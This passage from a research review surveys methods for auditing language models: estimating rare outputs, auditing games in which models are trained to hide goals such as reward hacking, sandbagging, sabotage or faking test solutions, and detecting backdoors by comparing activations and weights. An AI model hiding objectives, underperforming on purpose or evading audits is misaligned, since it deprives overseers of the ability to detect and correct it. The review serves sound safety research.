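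These results show that no known method can quickly answer such questions for every possible network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to analyse. Programs routinely solve large logical formulas that come from practical problems, and trained networks may also have helpful structure. The networks that pick the largest number have such structure. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ sequences to run, but the computation needed for the proof based on three different numbers grows only with the square of the sequence length. Because of the worst-case results, researchers still have to find such structure in each network before they can rely on it, and full access doesn't ensure that it is there.

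### Estimating rare outputs

Researchers might settle for estimating how likely an output is instead of proving that it never occurs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. A million random runs without the output only put an upper bound of 3 in a million on its probability.

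One approach is to search for inputs that produce the rare output, make them more common in testing, and then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose a certain kind of input occurs once in ten million times and always produces the output. A researcher who makes it a million times more common will see it in about one run in ten, and can count each case as a millionth of a case. Ten thousand runs would give about 1,000 cases, so the corrected estimate would be about one in ten million, which is the true rate. This requires a search that finds the right inputs. If it misses a second kind of input that also produces the output, the estimate will usually be too low.

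In the other approach, the researcher runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the scores it gives its possible outputs, and extrapolates to the extreme scores that would produce the rare output. This doesn't require an example of the rare output, so it comes closer to predicting behaviour that nobody has observed, but a small error in the fit can change the estimate a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve and the rare output needs a score five standard deviations above the average, its probability is about 3 in 10 million. If the true standard deviation is 25% larger, the same score is only four standard deviations above the average, and the probability is about 100 times as high.

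In Wu and Hilton's tests on small transformers, searching for inputs did better than extrapolating, and both did better than random sampling. They argue that stronger guarantees about worst-case behaviour will need new methods.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) still relies on sampling, though it uses the model's activations to guide the process. In one set of tests, its estimates ranged from about 5 to 13 in 100,000, depending partly on which layer the activations came from. The reported spread was often larger than the estimate.

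Wu and Hilton's estimates also depend on a formal description of which inputs occur and how often. Like the bound from random sampling, they don't cover any kind of input that the description leaves out.

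## Tests on models whose hidden properties are known

Researchers rarely know how much they have missed in a network, because nobody has a list of everything there was to find. One way round this is an auditing game, in which researchers deliberately train a property into a model and ask people who don't know what it is to look for it. Jonas and Kording also studied a known system, but they knew how the 6502 worked, whereas auditors start without the answer. If full access protects researchers from a bad choice of inputs, auditors who have it should find properties they had no particular reason to test for.

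### A model with a secret goal

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores for answers in training without doing what the developers wanted. Three of four teams of human auditors found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

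Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and people can take part only once because they then know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes repeating the test with AI agents, language models that can use tools and work through many steps. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this.

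Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. Full access to the weights doesn't include the training data, which companies that release weights often keep private. An auditor who searches that data may read about a behaviour without learning anything from the weights, so a win in this game doesn't clearly show what the weights alone would have revealed. The success rates may also be unrepresentative, because Anthropic developed its agents on the same game that it used to test them.

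Another of Anthropic's agents used only conversation, holding hundreds in parallel, and found 7 of the 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. However, a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models with fourteen hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Each behaviour appears in four versions, two trained on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one version was trained more strongly than the other not to confess. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

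| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts supplied | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many prompts supplied | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with many prompts supplied | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools, without the supplied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
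| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best set-ups used the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote varied prompts, and without those prompts the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. This is strong evidence for the sceptics, because better inputs helped the agent most.

Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. But having these models continue raw text reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools using internals did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

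The internals sometimes contained useful information that the agent failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. An SAE showed latents related to the format of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that agents often see relevant evidence without turning it into the right hypothesis. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable one might have done better.

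The inputs also limited what these tools could show. The SAEs and the other tools that read activations used 50 general-purpose prompts. One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. None of the tools using internals helped the agent find it, perhaps because nothing in those prompts triggered it. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent had not thought of this input, and with it the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

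Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations that a separate program had started from 106 fixed instructions, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. With these summaries, the agent found one model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. It found another model's strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Different starting instructions would presumably have favoured different behaviours.

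Human auditors can also fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors with access to the internals of five models had to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. They classified one model correctly, or two when they could also train the models.

### Subtracting the original model

The AuditBench tools that used model internals examined each altered model on its own. Auditors have done better by comparing a model with the version from before the hidden property was added.

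Suppose a unit starts with weights of (1, 0) on x₁ and x₂, so it ignores x₂. Fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples, changes its weights to (1, 1). The table shows what a researcher gets by subtracting the old unit from the new one. The second row shows a unit that already added x₁ and x₂ before fine-tuning.

| Weights before and after | Change in activation if x₂ is always 1 | Change in activation if x₂ is always 0 | Change in weights |
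|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | 1 on every input | 0 on every input | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), then (1, 1) | 0 on every input | 0 on every input | (0, 0) |

If x₂ is always 1, the new unit viewed alone would again seem to detect only x₁. Subtracting the old unit's activations removes x₁'s contribution, because both units received the same inputs, and leaves a constant 1. That constant doesn't identify x₂, but it shows that something has changed. If x₂ is always 0, the two units' activations are the same, though their weights still differ. If the unit already used x₂ before fine-tuning, comparing activations or weights won't reveal that it does. A reference model makes the search much smaller, but only by limiting it to what fine-tuning changed.

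Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide what is probably the best evidence for the optimists. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had learned to love cats. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

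δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

They then converted δ into a list of words that the model associates with it. They also steered the model, which means they added a multiple of δ to its activations while it answered unrelated questions. The cat-loving model had trained only on sequences of numbers, but the words for its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a cosy cat coffee.

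An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, for example, naming cakes as the subject was enough. The agent's success rate was 82% when it sent no prompts, while an agent with 50 prompts but no activation differences reached 39%. Both agents could prompt the original model as well as the altered one, so the advantage came from the activations and not just from having a model to compare with. Almost any text worked as input, and nobody had to guess a subject such as cats beforehand. However, the agent with activation differences gave a largely complete description of the fine-tuning for only 30% of the models.

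Minder and colleagues warn against expecting this from ordinary models, because they conclude that the traces in their test models are artificially strong. Every example in a narrow fine-tuning set concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its error by always representing that subject, even when processing unrelated text. They tested this explanation by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. The models then predicted their fine-tuning text less well, and two of the three predicted unrelated text better. The broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no detectable trace, while training for a whole professional domain left a partial one.

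### Comparing weights

Subtracting the weights needs no inputs. If W is the table of weights in one part of a network, the change is ΔW = W(after) − W(before). A standard method from linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, splits the effect of this change on any incoming activation a into a sum:

ΔW a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

Each v is a direction that the new weights respond to, the matching u is the direction they write to, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms run from strongest to weakest, so if fine-tuning mainly taught the model one thing, the first few terms may capture most of it. The adding unit example has a single term, which responds only to x₂.

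Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They used the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight tables in every layer. Their program records how closely activations on ordinary chats line up with each direction, and flags any input that falls outside the range seen so far. In eight of nine set-ups, it flagged at least 93% of the model's responses to prompts with the trigger and less than 1% of ordinary text. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, which they attribute partly to the chats used to set the normal range. They also tried the method without the original model, using directions in the finished weights, and the results ranged from perfect to almost random.

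This program detects a trigger when somebody uses it, not beforehand. The directions come from the weights alone, but the weights don't show what each direction represents. To interpret the directions, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three publicly released models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) and had a language model summarise the chats that lined up most and least with each one. They acknowledge that this can find only behaviours that appear in the chats, so it would miss a backdoor if no chat contained its trigger.

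The researchers still made some real discoveries, since nobody had planted anything for them to find. The summaries for 26 of Qwen's directions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. When the researchers then gave all three models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. They believe nobody had documented this habit before. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. But finding no direction for a subject is little evidence that the fine-tuning data didn't include it. Political material made up about 2% to 4% of the examples sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data, and none of the summaries for OLMo's directions mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that the material may not have changed how the model behaves.

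A newer approach converts the directions directly into words. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, such as one that made the model bring up a certain topic. They ranked every token in its vocabulary by how well it matched the changes in the weights. The best version put a word naming the hidden behaviour among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. It uses some ordinary text to estimate how a direction in the middle of the network affects the output, but it needs no examples of the trigger. As in the table above, it could find backdoors that left almost no trace in activations on ordinary text. Other backdoors were easier to find from activations, and no single method worked on every backdoor.

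The high ranks overstate what an auditor would learn. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because computing it requires knowing the right word beforehand. An auditor would see many lists of words and have to notice which one mattered. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. A trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. So the ranking shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a word, and an auditor still has to test whether that word switches on a hidden behaviour.

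### What planted properties cannot test

The people who design an auditing game must be able to describe the property they plant, because they need to write or select training data that produces it, and a judge needs a description to compare with the auditors' guesses. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in one sentence. The cat-loving model is a partial exception because its training data never mentioned cats, but its designers still chose that preference and could test for it. None of these experiments shows whether auditors would find a feature that people have no word for, like those Victor describes in synthesised images.

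The success rates are also hard to generalize. Finding the subject for 30 of 33 models gives a fair idea of how often the same method would work on other models made in the same way. The figure would apply to the properties that a company's full training process puts into a model only if the planted properties resembled a random sample of them, and they don't. Auditors in these games also usually know that there may be something to find, and roughly what sort of thing it is. They may get no credit for finding something real that wasn't planted. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could report a genuine problem and still fail.

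The method used to plant a property matters about as much as the auditors' tools. Across all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined two public collections of models with planted behaviours. Many of the models had become worse at ordinary conversation, and measures of such side effects predicted how well interpretability methods would recover the behaviour. A tool may therefore seem good or bad partly because planting the property damaged the model.

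### Behaviours that nobody planted

Anthropic has tested its pre-release auditing procedure on planted cases. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal themselves, so the result applies to models that make little effort to hide what they are doing.

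In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that arose naturally. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly real conversations, and had another language model pick out surprising answers. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 explanations of a short program that picks random numbers. When the agent renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The model had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

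The researchers used these cases to test three tools that read activations, including SAEs. They gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and had it predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, although similar tools had helped auditors find planted properties. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted property often shows up as something out of place, such as activations related to a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, like the word "max". The tools generally detected both the cause and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's output included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

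This result is a serious challenge to the hope that success rates from auditing games will carry over, but it has limits. The tools could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that the language model was supposed to predict. The researchers also did not test methods that read weights or trace circuits, which they mention as a possible remedy. Their own procedure, which needed no access to the models' internals, found thousands of behaviours by running many inputs and editing them, the kind of easy, repeated testing that Olah had in mind.

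Karvonen and colleagues also re-examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of some strange behaviour. In every case, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tools had found something nobody would have thought of. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the causes, which may have made the guessing easier.

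Anthropic already uses such tools on models it releases. In its safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, it applies them to questions such as whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Researchers can't easily settle such questions by editing the prompt, and nobody deliberately trained the answers into the models. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic presents most of these findings with caveats about how reliable the tools are.
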